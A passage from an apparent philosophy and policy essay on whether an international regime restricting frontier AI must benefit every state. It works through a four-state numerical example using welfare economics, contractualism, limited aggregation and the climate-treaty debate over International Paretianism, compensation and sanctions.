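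Almost every large policy harms someone. Hicks pointed out that any ordinary change in economic policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other. A government that refused to harm anyone could hardly act. Zerbe and Scott argue that compensating the losers often costs more than the policy gains, because the government has to identify them, work out what they lost and pay them. This is less of a problem for an AI regime because only a few states have a frontier program to give up, but estimating what each would lose is still hard.

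### Unpaid compensation, rich winners and biased estimates

If the leader could pay the capable excluded state 8.1 but keeps the money, that state's citizens are no better off. DeMartino (2015), in *Harming Irreparably*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen: "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" If the winners do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and doesn't need the Kaldor–Hicks test to justify it. The test is therefore needed only when the losers are not compensated, which is when it is hardest to defend.

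A supporter of the aggregate test can reasonably answer that the regime is an improvement because it does more good than harm in total. But this answer compares one party's gain with another's loss, and Kaldor and Hicks designed their test to avoid such comparisons.

DeMartino also doubts that money can make up for every harm. Economists usually assume that some sum would leave a person as well off as before, but DeMartino thinks there may be no such sum for people who lose a basic right, their self-respect or a valued way of life. Some citizens of an excluded state might feel that no sum could make up for losing the freedom to decide for themselves whether to build a powerful technology. The four-state example includes that freedom in B and so assumes that money could make up for its loss.

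Measuring total benefit in money also favors the rich, because what people will pay depends on what they have. Suppose a regime lets companies in the leading state earn an extra $20 billion but makes AI-assisted medicine too expensive for several poor countries. If those countries could have paid only $10 billion for the medicine, the regime passes the total-benefit test, even if the medicine would have saved many lives and the extra profits would save none.

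Welfare weights are the usual remedy. They require comparing different people's welfare, which many economists still reject, but Ng defends such comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Hicks's remark about equal weights also supports weighting, because anyone who adds up dollars without weights has still chosen to count a dollar the same for rich and poor. Governments would probably argue over the weights, but an analyst could show how the verdict changes under several sets of them.

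A harder problem is that the regime's designers are likely to calculate the total benefit themselves, and they have a stake in the answer. In the example, the leader receives 72 percent of the winners' gains, and it could make the regime pass the test by choosing a high enough estimate of the race risk. The designers have even more freedom in choosing a value for the future, which nobody can check against experience. Valuing future generations at 1,000 units lowers the race risk at which the regime breaks even from 8.7 percent to 5.7 percent, just above the 5 percent risk that remains under the regime.

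Assessors from outside the leading states could reduce this bias. They could publish the total benefit under a range of risk estimates, with and without counting future generations, so that an excluded state could see which assumptions the verdict depends on. But independent experts also disagree about the risk from AI, and their independence doesn't settle how much future people's welfare should count.

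### Whether losses even out

Some economists defend uncompensated losses by looking at many policies together. If governments consistently adopt policies whose benefits exceed their costs, people who lose from one policy will gain from others, and almost everyone should be better off overall. DeMartino, who rejects this defense, quotes the economist Deirdre McCloskey's version, which contrasts a society that forbade every innovation that harmed anyone, and so stayed at $3 a day, with one that allowed innovation and reached $137.

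Zerbe and Scott tested the idea by simulation. They generated sets of up to 100 public projects, each with total benefits above its costs. Each project benefited a random part of the population, and everyone shared the costs roughly as Americans share federal income tax. After about 20 projects, around 90 percent of people had gained overall, and further projects did little to raise that figure. The rest were mostly people in the top tax brackets, who paid about 70 percent of the costs without receiving larger benefits. When Zerbe and Scott divided the costs equally, everyone gained in most simulations.

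They then made winners of one project more likely to win the next. When this changed a person's chances by less than 10 percent each time, at least 90 percent of people still gained overall in 91 percent of the simulations. When they included effects of up to 30 percent, this was true in only 60 percent of the simulations. With stronger effects, the results varied so much that Zerbe and Scott could no longer assume that everyone was likely to benefit.

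DeMartino says that losses even out only if no loss, or series of losses, is so large that a person never recovers, and if winning and losing are effectively random, so that a loss now doesn't make another more likely. DeMartino argues that economic reforms have often failed to meet these conditions. In the United States, for instance, investors and people with high incomes benefited from trade liberalization, then financial liberalization, then tax reform, while many displaced workers never found work that paid as well. Bet On It's *Everyone Gains* adds that some losers don't live long enough to see the later gains, and that some can be identified from the start, so they can't expect to gain even when the policy begins.

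A restrictive AI regime that lasts for decades would badly violate these conditions. It is one very large decision, and the capable excluded state loses 30 percent of B. That loss isn't random, because the designers know in advance which countries have AI companies to close. And if AI becomes a main source of wealth and military power, a state without its own frontier program will have less to bargain with in later negotiations.

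Suppose the excluded state would normally gain 1 unit from each later global agreement, and governments conclude one every three years. It would need nine agreements, or 27 years, to recover the 8.1 units it lost. If its weaker position cuts the average gain to a quarter of a unit, it would need 33 agreements, or about a century. If it loses on average from later agreements too, it never recovers.

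A race could be worse in this respect. One country might win and dictate terms for decades, and extinction would rule out later policies that might make up for a loss. A regime that prevents both outcomes gives losses more time to even out. But this is another reason to prefer a halt that binds the leaders, since leaders who carried on could use their growing advantage to win later negotiations too. A fixed term would also help if excluded states still had enough expertise and bargaining power to negotiate better terms when it ended.

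## Requiring that every party benefit

In the four-state example, the capable excluded state may need decades to recover the 8.1 units it loses, if it ever does. Its government could reply that the length of the wait doesn't matter, because the other states had no right to impose the loss, however much they gained. Anyone who agrees is treating the party-by-party test as a moral requirement that no total gain can override.

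The requirement comes in stricter and weaker versions:

- No affected party may lose, even if someone offers to pay for the loss.
- No party may lose without compensation. The others may restrict the capable excluded state if they pay it at least 8.1.
- No party may suffer a severe uncompensated loss. Parties have to put up with smaller ones.
- The worst-off party must do as well as possible, a rule that philosophers call maximin. A loss to a better-off party doesn't count against the regime.

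The table shows how the regime fares under each version. The last column gives the race risk above which the regime passes, if the risk under the regime stays at 5 percent. A severe loss means losing more than a quarter of expected value.

| Requirement | Verdict at a race risk of 20 percent | Passes above |
|---|---|---|
| No affected party may lose | Fails | 33.5 percent |
| No party may lose without compensation | Fails unless the capable excluded state receives 8.1 | 33.5 percent without payments, 8.7 percent with them |
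| No severe uncompensated loss | Passes | 11.3 percent |
| Worst-off party does as well as possible | Passes, compared with the race | 9.75 percent |

The capable excluded state loses about 17 percent of its expected value, and whether that loss is severe depends on the threshold chosen. If a 10 percent loss counted as severe, the regime would pass only if the race risk were above 26.1 percent.

Maximin does the least for the capable excluded state, which still has 39.9 after its loss, compared with 18.05 for the poor state. Any payment from the leader should therefore go to the poor state. But the leader could have to give up far more under maximin than under the other versions. If governments could move benefits between states freely, maximin would require transfers until all four had about 52.5. The leader expects 80 in the race, so it would be much better off without a regime.

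### Separate lives

The best-known argument for protecting each party is about individual people. Someone who gives up an evening out to study for an exam benefits later, but when a government takes from one person to benefit another, the first person gets nothing back. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, denied that any larger social being exists whose overall gain could make up for this loss. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," he wrote, in a passage that Essential Scholars (2022) quotes.

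John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce. According to Scanlon (2025) in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Rawls thought that utilitarians replace impartial concern for each person with concern for one impersonal sum, as if a single spectator felt everyone's pleasures and pains. In the four-state example, no single state receives the total gain of 25.95.

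Rawls and Nozick drew very different conclusions from the separateness of persons. Rawls's difference principle permits major inequalities in a society's basic institutions only if they benefit the worst off, which is close to maximin. Nozick rejected that kind of redistribution and held that rights limit what people may do to one another, whatever good would come of it. So the separateness of persons is a reason not to judge a regime by its total benefit alone, but it doesn't establish that a regime must leave nobody worse off. It also applies to persons rather than states, and some South Koreans might gain from a regime that made South Korea as a whole worse off.

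### Being stopped and being left unhelped

The capable excluded state has a complaint that the poor state lacks. The poor state never had a frontier program, so a leader that keeps its AI to itself is at worst failing to help it. The capable excluded state has companies working on frontier AI, and the other states force it to close them. Most people think stopping someone requires more justification than declining to help.

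An agreement's many signatories do not automatically justify imposing it on another country. Essential Scholars takes from Nozick the principle that a group may not do what its members may not do individually. If the United States would wrong South Korea by shutting down South Korean AI companies, it would still wrong South Korea if China and fifty other countries supported the shutdown.

The signatories can answer that frontier development endangers them and that they may protect themselves. Nozick's view partly supports this answer. He let people prohibit some activities that merely risk harming others, provided they compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. In one of his examples, people may keep a driver with epilepsy off the road for their own safety, but they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with taxi fares. He did not think they owe anything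 to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others.

Whether an excluded state resembles the driver or the roulette player depends on what the leader does. If the leader continues to develop frontier AI, it can hardly call South Korea's development Russian roulette, unless Korean developers are far more careless. It is treating frontier development as a normal activity that is too dangerous for some states to do, as driving is for some people, and on Nozick's principle it owes the excluded states compensation. If a halt binds everyone, governments can consistently say that no state may expose the rest to this danger. South Korea's claim to compensation is then weaker, although it might still lose more from the halt than most countries do.

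### Cooperation for mutual advantage

Theories that base morality on a bargain between self-interested parties lead more directly to the strict test. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that rational people accept moral constraints because each of them does better when everyone observes them, so a party that gains nothing has no reason to comply. Gerald Gaus, whose view Scanlon groups with Gauthier's, held that every citizen must have sufficient reason to prefer a principle to having no principle at all in that area of life. If we replace the citizens with states and the absence of a principle with the AI race, this becomes the party-by-party test.

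Gauthier also wanted the parties to divide the gains from cooperation fairly. When they can divide the gains freely, his bargaining rule gives them equal shares. The leader and the capable excluded state together gain 16.4 from the regime (24.5 minus 8.1). To split this equally, the leader would have to pay the excluded state 16.3, about twice the break-even transfer.

However, what a party can claim also depends on where the bargaining starts. Gauthier did not let parties count what they would gain by making others worse off. Under this rule, an excluded state that would profit from a race by endangering everyone else could not demand full compensation for those profits, so the fair payment to it might be smaller.

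Mutual advantage is also a poor basis for protecting the weak. The poor state has no program to give up, so the others gain nothing from its cooperation, and a regime that harmed it wouldn't break any bargain. Scanlon (1982), in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, finds it extremely implausible that morality gives no protection to those who can't offer a benefit in return. The 2025 paper makes a related objection to Gaus's rule, that one person who doesn't care about certain others, or thinks they don't deserve help, could block any duty to help them.

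### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, also requires that rules be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. What counts as reasonable depends on everyone's reasons, because the person objecting is supposed to look for principles that others could accept too. So if South Korea objects that it would do better in a race, it must also consider what the race would do to others.

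In his 1982 essay, Scanlon compares two arrangements, A and E. Average welfare is higher under A, but a few people, the Losers, are extremely badly off. Under E, nobody is nearly as badly off. The Losers seem to have good grounds for rejecting A, and the higher average doesn't defeat their objection, since it might only reflect very slight benefits to a great many people. But being worst off doesn't guarantee that their objection succeeds. Scanlon weighs their complaint against those of individuals who would do worse under E. The complaint is weaker the better off the Losers are under A, or the more someone else must sacrifice to help them. His view therefore differs from maximin.

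In the race, a citizen of the ally has a 20 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe, compared with 5 percent under the regime. A citizen of the capable excluded state is also less likely to die under the regime, but loses a substantial part of their income. If a 15-point higher chance of death is a heavier burden than the lost income, the ally's citizen can reasonably reject the race, and the excluded state's citizen can't reasonably reject the regime. This comparison doesn't add up benefits across people, yet it favors a regime that leaves one party worse off by its own calculation. So someone can reject total benefit as the test of a regime without requiring every change to be a Pareto improvement.

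One way to make such comparisons precise is the Complaint Model, which Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, sets out and then criticizes. The person with the largest complaint can reject an arrangement. A complaint grows with how much the person loses compared with their best alternative, and with how badly off they are. In Voorhoeve's illustration, the size of a complaint is the difference between the square roots of the person's well-being in the two situations, so losing a unit matters more to someone who has little. If the expected values in the four-state example measure well-being, the complaints are:

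| State | Complaint against the race | Complaint against the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.28 | 0 |
| Ally | 0.57 | 0 |
| Poor state | 0.25 | 0 |
| Capable excluded state | 0 | 0.61 |

The regime wins only because of the leader, the richest of the four. The leader's complaint would still be the largest, at 0.80, even if its only gain from the regime were the lower risk. Without the leader, the capable excluded state would have the largest complaint and could reject the regime.

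Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model because it can sacrifice everyone else's prospects to spare one person a large loss. Suppose that 900 people spread around the coast of an island have a disease that steadily gets worse until they get treatment. If the treatment goes by one road, it reaches the first resident on day 1 and the last on day 900. If it goes by another, it reaches that last resident on day 2 and everyone else two days later than by the first road. Under the model, the second road is better, since the last resident would otherwise wait 898 days longer and nobody else loses more than two days. But the wait at every position in the queue is a day longer, from the shortest (two days instead of one) to the longest (901 instead of 900). Negotiators who cared only about sparing South Korea a large loss could make the same mistake.

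### Exemptions, security and numbers

A capable excluded state might ask for an exemption. Suppose that exempting only that state would raise the risk from 5 to 7 percent. Its expected value would rise from 39.9 to 55.8, while the ally's would fall only from 47.5 to 46.5. In a one-to-one comparison, the excluded state has a much stronger complaint than the ally.

Scanlon would object that this comparison is about a single act, when we should be judging general principles. A principle that lets everyone pollute can do a great deal of harm, even though one person's pollution may do almost none. Likewise, a principle that exempted every state with a lot to lose might exempt enough states to restart the race.

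General principles can also strengthen the excluded state's case. Scanlon discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Grey could give White an organ, shortening Grey's life by a few years and lengthening White's by many more. Scanlon thinks Grey may keep the organ, because people have strong reason to want secure control of their own bodies. Governments have a similar reason to want assurance that stronger states won't close their industries whenever somebody else would gain more. South Korea's complaint about being excluded is therefore about losing this assurance as well as income. The analogy is imperfect, though, since Grey doesn't endanger anyone by keeping the organ.

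Scanlon used to compare only the strongest individual reason on each side. This made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one, because all six have equally strong reasons to want rescue. Scanlon now considers the restriction a mistake. On his revised account, one of the five has a reason that balances the lone stranger's, and the reasons of the other four decide the matter in favor of the five. Citizens of an excluded state would similarly have to consider everyone whose risk of death a race increases.

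The revised account is clearest when everyone faces the same harm. Comparing deaths with lost income requires some idea of how many smaller burdens balance a larger one, and Scanlon doesn't know of a satisfactory general account of this. *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* (Zhang 2024) describes how the number of people affected should count as among the most vexing questions for moral theories that reject consequentialism.

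### Limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position called limited aggregation. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve accounts for both judgments by adding up claims only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.

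A later paper, Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), explains how strong a claim must be to count against a stronger one. Suppose someone can use their own resources either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to save a stranger's life. Morality permits them to help themselves, so claims to avoid paraplegia count against a claim to avoid death, and enough of them can outweigh it. But they may not cure their own headache instead of saving the stranger, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In an online survey of 532 people, 64 percent gave this pair of answers. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general think.

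In the four-state example, the strongest claims probably belong to people who would face a 15-point higher chance of death in the race. Their strength depends partly on whether we judge them before the outcome, when everyone is only at risk, or afterwards. Losing 30 percent of B may be serious enough to count against these claims, since many people would think it permissible to avoid such a loss instead of reducing a stranger's risk. But everyone faces the higher risk, including the people who would bear the loss, so the regime probably passes. Slightly higher prices for AI services might not count at all, even if billions of people paid them.

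Limited aggregation also restricts the arguments the leader can make for the regime. Suppose the 10 units the regime adds to the leader's B consist of small gains to a very large number of shareholders. If these gains are trivial compared with what each citizen of the excluded state loses, they can't help justify that loss. Leaving them out reduces the total gain from 25.95 to 16.45. This is still a net gain, but the regime's defenders have to rely on the lower risk of catastrophe rather than the leader's profits.

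Mann (2026) builds on Voorhoeve's account and defends it against prominent objections. One difficulty is that the priority between two options can depend on what else is available, because a stronger claim can make weaker ones irrelevant. In AI policy, this would give governments a motive to present every restriction as protection against mass death, so that smaller economic losses no longer counted. An excluded state would need independent evidence that its exclusion reduces that risk.

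### Does the test give every state a veto?

If a regime must benefit every party, a single government might be able to block an agreement that protects everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane raise this problem with the proposal that a global institution is legitimate only if every state consents to it. The proposal is meant to stop strong states from exploiting weak ones, but Buchanan and Keohane object that it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies." A government that systematically violates its citizens' rights is illegitimate, so its consent can't make an institution legitimate. It is hard to see why its refusal should make one illegitimate.

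They also doubt that weak states need a veto. Weak states are a majority in multilateral institutions, and powerful states generally threaten them more by acting outside these institutions than by dominating the institutions from within. This is an argument for accepting an imperfect AI regime over a race in which the United States and China do as they please. The argument is less persuasive if the regime leaves those two free to develop frontier AI and restrains only other states.

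Even a democracy's refusal isn't always decisive. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a democracy that is fighting an unjust war and opposes an institution created to restrain such wars. A government determined to build superintelligence despite the danger to everyone else might be in a similar position. But Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a legitimate institution has the consent of democracies, so opposition from South Korea, Japan and France together would count heavily against an AI regime.

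These are good reasons not to require unanimous consent. But a state can have a claim not to be made worse off without having a veto over the regime. A veto lets a government refuse for any reason, including to get more compensation. In the four-state example, the winners gain 34.05, and a capable excluded state with a veto could hold out for almost all of that gain. If the state has only a claim, the others owe it 8.1, and once they have compensated it, they can go ahead even if its government refuses to sign.

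The claim to compensation also protects people whom a veto would not. A dictator could use a veto to demand weapons or money for the ruling family, but a claim based on what the population loses gives the other states reason to provide compensation that reaches the population. A weak democracy might sign a harmful agreement because staying out would harm it even more, which is why Buchanan and Keohane think that joining the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary for such states. A state that signs under this pressure has given up its veto but still has a claim to compensation.

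If a government had the final say on how much its state would lose, however, it could exaggerate the loss and turn the claim back into a veto. International Paretianism, the principle that a feasible treaty must leave no state worse off in its own judgment, has to rely on governments' judgments because it concerns what they will sign. A moral claim can use an independent estimate instead, although outsiders may undervalue something that matters to the state's citizens, such as control over their own technology.

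The claim doesn't have to be absolute either. If the winners couldn't compensate the capable excluded state, the stronger complaints of people who would face a higher chance of death in a race might outweigh its loss. In the example, the leader could easily afford the break-even transfer, so it can't cite inability to pay as an excuse.

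## Mutual gain as a condition of agreement: the climate treaty debate

Governments that feel no moral duty to compensate an excluded state may still pay it to get it to sign. In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) make this practical case for mutual gain in climate policy, arguing that states will join a treaty only if they expect to gain from it. They urge people to stop trying to use a climate treaty to redistribute wealth or right past wrongs. If the same holds for AI, the party-by-party test matters even to people who reject every moral version of it.

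### A limit on what states will sign

The law professors Posner and Weisbach call the principle International Paretianism. In their 2010 book, *Climate Change Justice*, they write that "all states must believe themselves better off by their lights" as a result of the treaty (quoted in Bernstein 2015, *Climate Change and Justice*). Better off means compared with business as usual, a world without the treaty, which for AI means the AI race.

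In *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, a review of their book, Kelleher notes that Posner and Weisbach present International Paretianism as a pragmatic constraint and not an ethical one. Their ethical view is that policies should promote people's well-being. In effect, they use the aggregate test to choose the goal, which is a treaty that cuts emissions until a further cut would cost as much as the damage it prevents. They use International Paretianism, the party-by-party test, to rule out treaties that states wouldn't sign.

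They concede that the ordinary Pareto principle, which requires that a policy leave nobody worse off, is too strong for policies in general. Their example is a vaccine that saves a great many people but may harm a few, which a government that followed the principle strictly could not use. But a government can adopt a vaccination program over some citizens' objections, while no world government can impose a treaty on the United States.

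By this reasoning, the United States may demand payment for making deep cuts, because Bangladesh has far more to lose from climate change than the United States. Posner and Weisbach accept that a treaty might require very poor countries to pay rich ones. They write that it would be "a cruel irony" if arguments about justice prevented an agreement, since poor countries would suffer most without one. *Climate Justice*, a review of their book in the Michigan Law Review, agrees that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail a treaty. But it objects that the book gives justice too small a role, and it argues that developed countries have a special responsibility for the problem.

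In the four-state example, International Paretianism requires someone to pay the capable excluded state 8.1, the transfer at which it breaks even. The leader could easily afford this. On Posner and Weisbach's reasoning, the leader would be buying the excluded state's cooperation and would not have to agree that it owed anything.

### States that never join

The 2013 paper states the principle in two ways. One requires a treaty to advance the interests of every state that joins, and the other also requires it to leave no other state worse off. The difference often matters little for a climate treaty, because countries outside it usually benefit from other countries' emissions cuts. An AI regime could leave outside states worse off, so the choice of wording can determine whether it meets the principle.

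Suppose the leader and the ally sign an agreement and the capable excluded state refuses. The members cut off its supply of AI chips, which ends its frontier program, and impose trade sanctions that reduce its B to 30. With the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, its expected value is 28.5, compared with 48 in the race. The regime satisfies a principle that protects only members, because the leader gains 24.5 and the ally 7.5, but it fails one that protects every state, because the excluded state loses 19.5.

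Posner and Weisbach's practical argument supports only the narrower version. A state that would lose from a treaty can't stop other states from signing it unless it has some leverage over them. The United States and China could agree on a regime that both preferred to a race, and South Korea's losses would not make that agreement less feasible. Anyone who wanted to protect South Korea would have to rely on a moral version of the test or show that the regime couldn't work without its cooperation.

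### Paying states to stop causing harm

The philosopher John Broome also thinks that powerful countries will refuse to make sacrifices for the climate, and has proposed a solution that requires none. But he calls it unjust: "Receivers in effect bribe emitters not to harm them" (quoted in Budolfson 2021, *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*). The payments look fair only if we take the harm that emitters are already doing as the starting point.

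A worldwide halt to frontier AI could raise the same objection. Suppose the leader has to stop too, which lowers the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent but cuts the leader's B from 100 to 80. The other states' B values are the same as under the original regime. The leader now expects 78.4, which is 1.6 less than in the race, and the capable excluded state expects 41.16, a loss of 6.84. The ally gains 9 and the poor state 2.62. To satisfy International Paretianism, the ally and the poor state would have to hand over 8.44 of their combined gain of 11.62. Of that, 1.6 would go to the leader, the richest of the four states, in return for no longer endangering the others.

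The complaint has less force against paying an excluded state when the leader carries on with the same dangerous work.

*Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty* (Lefkowitz 2023) defends International Paretianism against the charge that its injustice makes it useless. It argues that an unjust treaty may still produce a less unjust world than business as usual would. Poor states might reject such a treaty out of resentment, but Lefkowitz points out that they have accepted unjust terms before. Several Central American countries joined CAFTA, a free trade agreement with the United States, even though it ignored or worsened earlier American injustices toward them.

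That is a reasonable answer to whether states would sign, but it doesn't address a worry about incentives. If governments pay whoever is most dangerous, other states have a reason to start frontier programs in order to be paid to stop.

### Whether everyone can gain at once

Budolfson doubts that payments between countries could leave every country better off in the climate case. In William Nordhaus's RICE model, which divides the world economy into regions, an optimal global carbon tax would make every region produce less than under business as usual until nearly 2100. If every country produces less, moving money between countries can't make them all richer.

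Future generations will benefit from emissions cuts and will probably be richer, so governments could borrow from them to compensate people alive today. If so, as Budolfson notes, almost every country could compensate its own citizens out of its future gains, and Bangladesh would not need to pay the United States. Posner and Weisbach's argument for payments from poor to rich therefore fails whether or not such borrowing is possible.

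Broome favors borrowing. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, describes the plan for a World Climate Bank, which would issue bonds to pay for green investment and compensation, including for owners of coal, oil and gas. Budolfson finds the idea exciting but worries that politicians would turn it into cuts to schools and pensions. *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2020) warns that some climate proposals amount to extorting future people, who can't refuse the terms.

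A restrictive AI regime has a similar problem with timing. In the four-state example, the total gain comes entirely from the lower risk of catastrophe, so governments that ignored that risk could not all be better off, however they divided what they had. If the danger is a few years away, the people who give up income also become safer. If it is sixty years away, most of the benefit goes to their grandchildren, and a government that cares only about current citizens would see mostly lost income.

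### What "feasible" means

A treaty might be infeasible because no government would sign it today, or for the very different reason that no government could ever be brought to sign it. Steele's *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions* challenges the feasibility assumptions behind International Paretianism and argues for considering a wider range of solutions.

Budolfson points out that it is a mistake to assume that, if states always act in their own interest, only treaties that benefit every state are feasible. A state's interest depends on what other states do. Suppose the members of a climate treaty put tariffs on goods from countries that don't comply. A large emitter might lose from cutting its emissions but lose even more from the tariffs. It would then comply, even though it would be worse off than under business as usual.

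Budolfson welcomes this, because sanctions could make rich emitters bear the costs of protecting poor countries. In an AI regime, the states best able to impose sanctions would probably be the leaders in AI, and they could use them to shift burdens onto weaker countries. Budolfson's objection to International Paretianism is sound in both cases, but it should reassure a poor country threatened by climate change, such as Bangladesh, more than a country that the AI leaders could sanction, such as South Korea.

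Lefkowitz defends the principle as one of instrumental rationality, meaning that it tells people how to pursue their goals given how states behave. States have extremely limited altruism toward foreigners, so anyone who wants a treaty should design one that serves its members. This defense needs only the government's own ranking of the outcomes, not a theory of the state's real interests.

However, those rankings can include fairness. South Korea might prefer the race to any regime that singled it out, and the leader might prefer the race to any regime that required it to pay compensation. No regime would then satisfy both governments, even if one could make both countries richer and safer. Bernstein argues that a just climate treaty would meet Posner and Weisbach's feasibility test better than one justified only by total welfare, because many people understand their country's interests partly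 in terms of values other than welfare. Lefkowitz's example of CAFTA suggests that governments often accept agreements they consider unfair, although a small country that wants access to the American market may have less choice than South Korea would.

A treaty can also benefit a state, in its government's view, while harming many of its citizens. For instance, a government might give up frontier AI in exchange for a military alliance, even though its engineers would lose their jobs. In a 2021 passage that Lefkowitz quotes, Weisbach writes that "using the word Paretianism" for the principle "was a mistake," because what a nation would do doesn't clearly correspond to what makes the individuals in it better off.

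Kelleher argues economists can promise that everyone could gain from moving to an optimal treaty only if they measure costs and benefits by what people would pay or accept. If they counted years of healthy life instead, Kelleher sees no realistic possibility of leaving every party at least as well off. A finance ministry could therefore record a gain from a treaty that shortened some of its citizens' lives.

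### Joining and benefiting

In economics, a participation constraint is the requirement that a party do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. In many models, what a party gets by staying out is fixed in advance. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales in which it can depend on who buys, because a buyer who stays out still suffers if a rival gets the goods.

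Suppose two countries would each gain 5 from owning a weapon and lose 20 if the other owned it. A seller tells each country that if it refuses to take part in the sale, the other will get the weapon. Each will then pay up to 20 for the seller to keep the weapon. The seller collects 40 without selling anything, compared with at most 25 from selling to one of them. Both countries have taken part voluntarily, and both are 20 worse off than if the seller had never approached them. Jehiel and colleagues show more generally that a seller does best by keeping the weapon, and charging countries for doing so, when the harm to others is much larger than the weapon's value to a buyer.

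Their model assumes the seller can commit to carrying out its threats. They were partly trying to explain Ukraine's position after the breakup of the Soviet Union, when it inherited a huge nuclear arsenal. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and received large payments from the United States and Russia, which feared the weapons would spread. A capable excluded state might have some of this bargaining power if other governments feared its AI program. It would have much less if they could cut off its supply of chips.

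Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, makes a similar argument about international institutions, using European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as case studies. Some states have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power." They can create an institution and benefit from it even if others stay out, and once they do, the others can no longer keep the original situation. A state may then join because being left out would be worse, even though it would have preferred that the institution never existed. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises this account of why states join but disputes Gruber's explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions.

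The capable excluded state is in this position if the members would cut off its chips and sanction it for staying out:

| Situation | B | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 80 percent | 48 |
| Regime, and the state joins | 42 | 95 percent | 39.9 |
| Regime, and the state stays out | 30 | 95 percent | 28.5 |

The state gains 11.4 by joining, so it signs, but it is 8.1 worse off than it would have been in the race. In general, a state joins a regime that harms it whenever membership is worth more to it than staying out but less than the race.

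Harsher sanctions increase the gain from joining without making the regime better for the state. If sanctions reduced its B outside the regime to 10, staying out would be worth only 9.5, and the gain from joining would rise to 30.4. The state would still be 8.1 worse off than in the race. The leader could even use the threat of sanctions to offer worse terms. With the original sanctions, the state would be willing to join if membership left it with a B of at least 30, and at 30 it would be 19.5 worse off than in the race.

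### Whether the threat would work

Sanctions may not be credible. Budolfson thinks that simple proposals for climate tariffs probably fail, because the targeted states would retaliate and make the tariffs too expensive to carry out. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* distinguishes punishing members that break the rules from punishing states that never join. Punishing states that never join places stricter demands on a coalition's size and membership, so governments are less likely to agree on it. But if they do, they may be able to secure the cooperation of every major emitter.

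Withholding AI chips could be an easier way to pressure a state than tariffs, since so few companies make the best ones. But South Korea is an important part of the chip industry and could retaliate.

If nobody punished the capable excluded state for staying out, it could keep its program. Its expected payoff would then be 55.8, the same as under an exemption that raised the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent, and more than it would get from either joining or the race. The state would join only if it thought the members were at least 58 percent likely to carry out their threat. If they also offered it the break-even transfer of 8.1, membership would be worth 48, and it would join if it thought they were at least 29 percent likely to do so. Compensation can therefore help founders who care only about getting signatures, because it lets them rely less on threats. The parties to the Montreal Protocol,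 the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, combined payments to developing countries with restrictions on trade with outsiders.

Budolfson suggests a more gradual approach, in which a climate treaty would begin with an emissions limit so loose that it cost nobody anything, tighten the limit every year, and let members tax imports from countries that didn't comply. States would join early because it was cheap, and by the time the limit became costly, the large membership would make leaving expensive. An AI regime could likewise start with a ceiling on training runs higher than anything South Korea planned and lower it each year. South Korea might have good reasons to sign and to stay in every year, and still end up worse off than in a race.

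Powerful states don't always insist on such harsh terms. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, they put legal safeguards into an organization's founding contract to win over weaker states, because cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate without voluntary participation. A regime that needed South Korean inspectors and chip companies to cooperate willingly might have to offer more than protection from sanctions.

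### What a signature shows

If South Korea signed an AI agreement, that would be evidence that its government expected to do at least as well inside the regime as outside it. It would not show that South Korea expected to do better than in a race, because sanctions would probably make refusing to sign worse than a race. It also would not show that most South Koreans gained.

A refusal is ambiguous too, because a state may refuse to join a regime that would benefit it. Suppose members have to pay for inspections, which reduces the ally's B from 50 to 48. The ally expects 45.6 if it joins and 47.5 if it stays out unpunished, since it benefits from the lower risk either way. It therefore refuses, even though joining would leave it 5.6 better off than the race. Penalizing the ally for free-riding would be easier to justify than penalizing the capable excluded state, even though the same sanctions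 might persuade both to join.

It is also unclear how much a coerced signature binds a state. Bernstein argues that a treaty proposal isn't suitable for creating binding obligations if a state would accept it only under pressure, or without understanding what it was agreeing to. On that view, South Korea might have little obligation to comply with a regime it had joined to escape sanctions. It would also have a practical reason to cheat or leave once the threat weakened. Founders who cite a state's signature as evidence that it benefits should therefore disclose what they threatened to do if it refused.

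## States or people, before or after the outcome is known

A regime that makes a state better off may still leave many of its citizens worse off, so anyone who applies the party-by-party test has to decide whether the parties are states or people. They also have to decide whether to judge the benefit before or after the outcome is known. A regime can be a good choice given the risks and still leave a country poorer than it would have been after a race that ended safely.

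### States and the people in them

If the parties are states, each state counts once. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tonga about 100,000, but the regime fails if either country loses from it.

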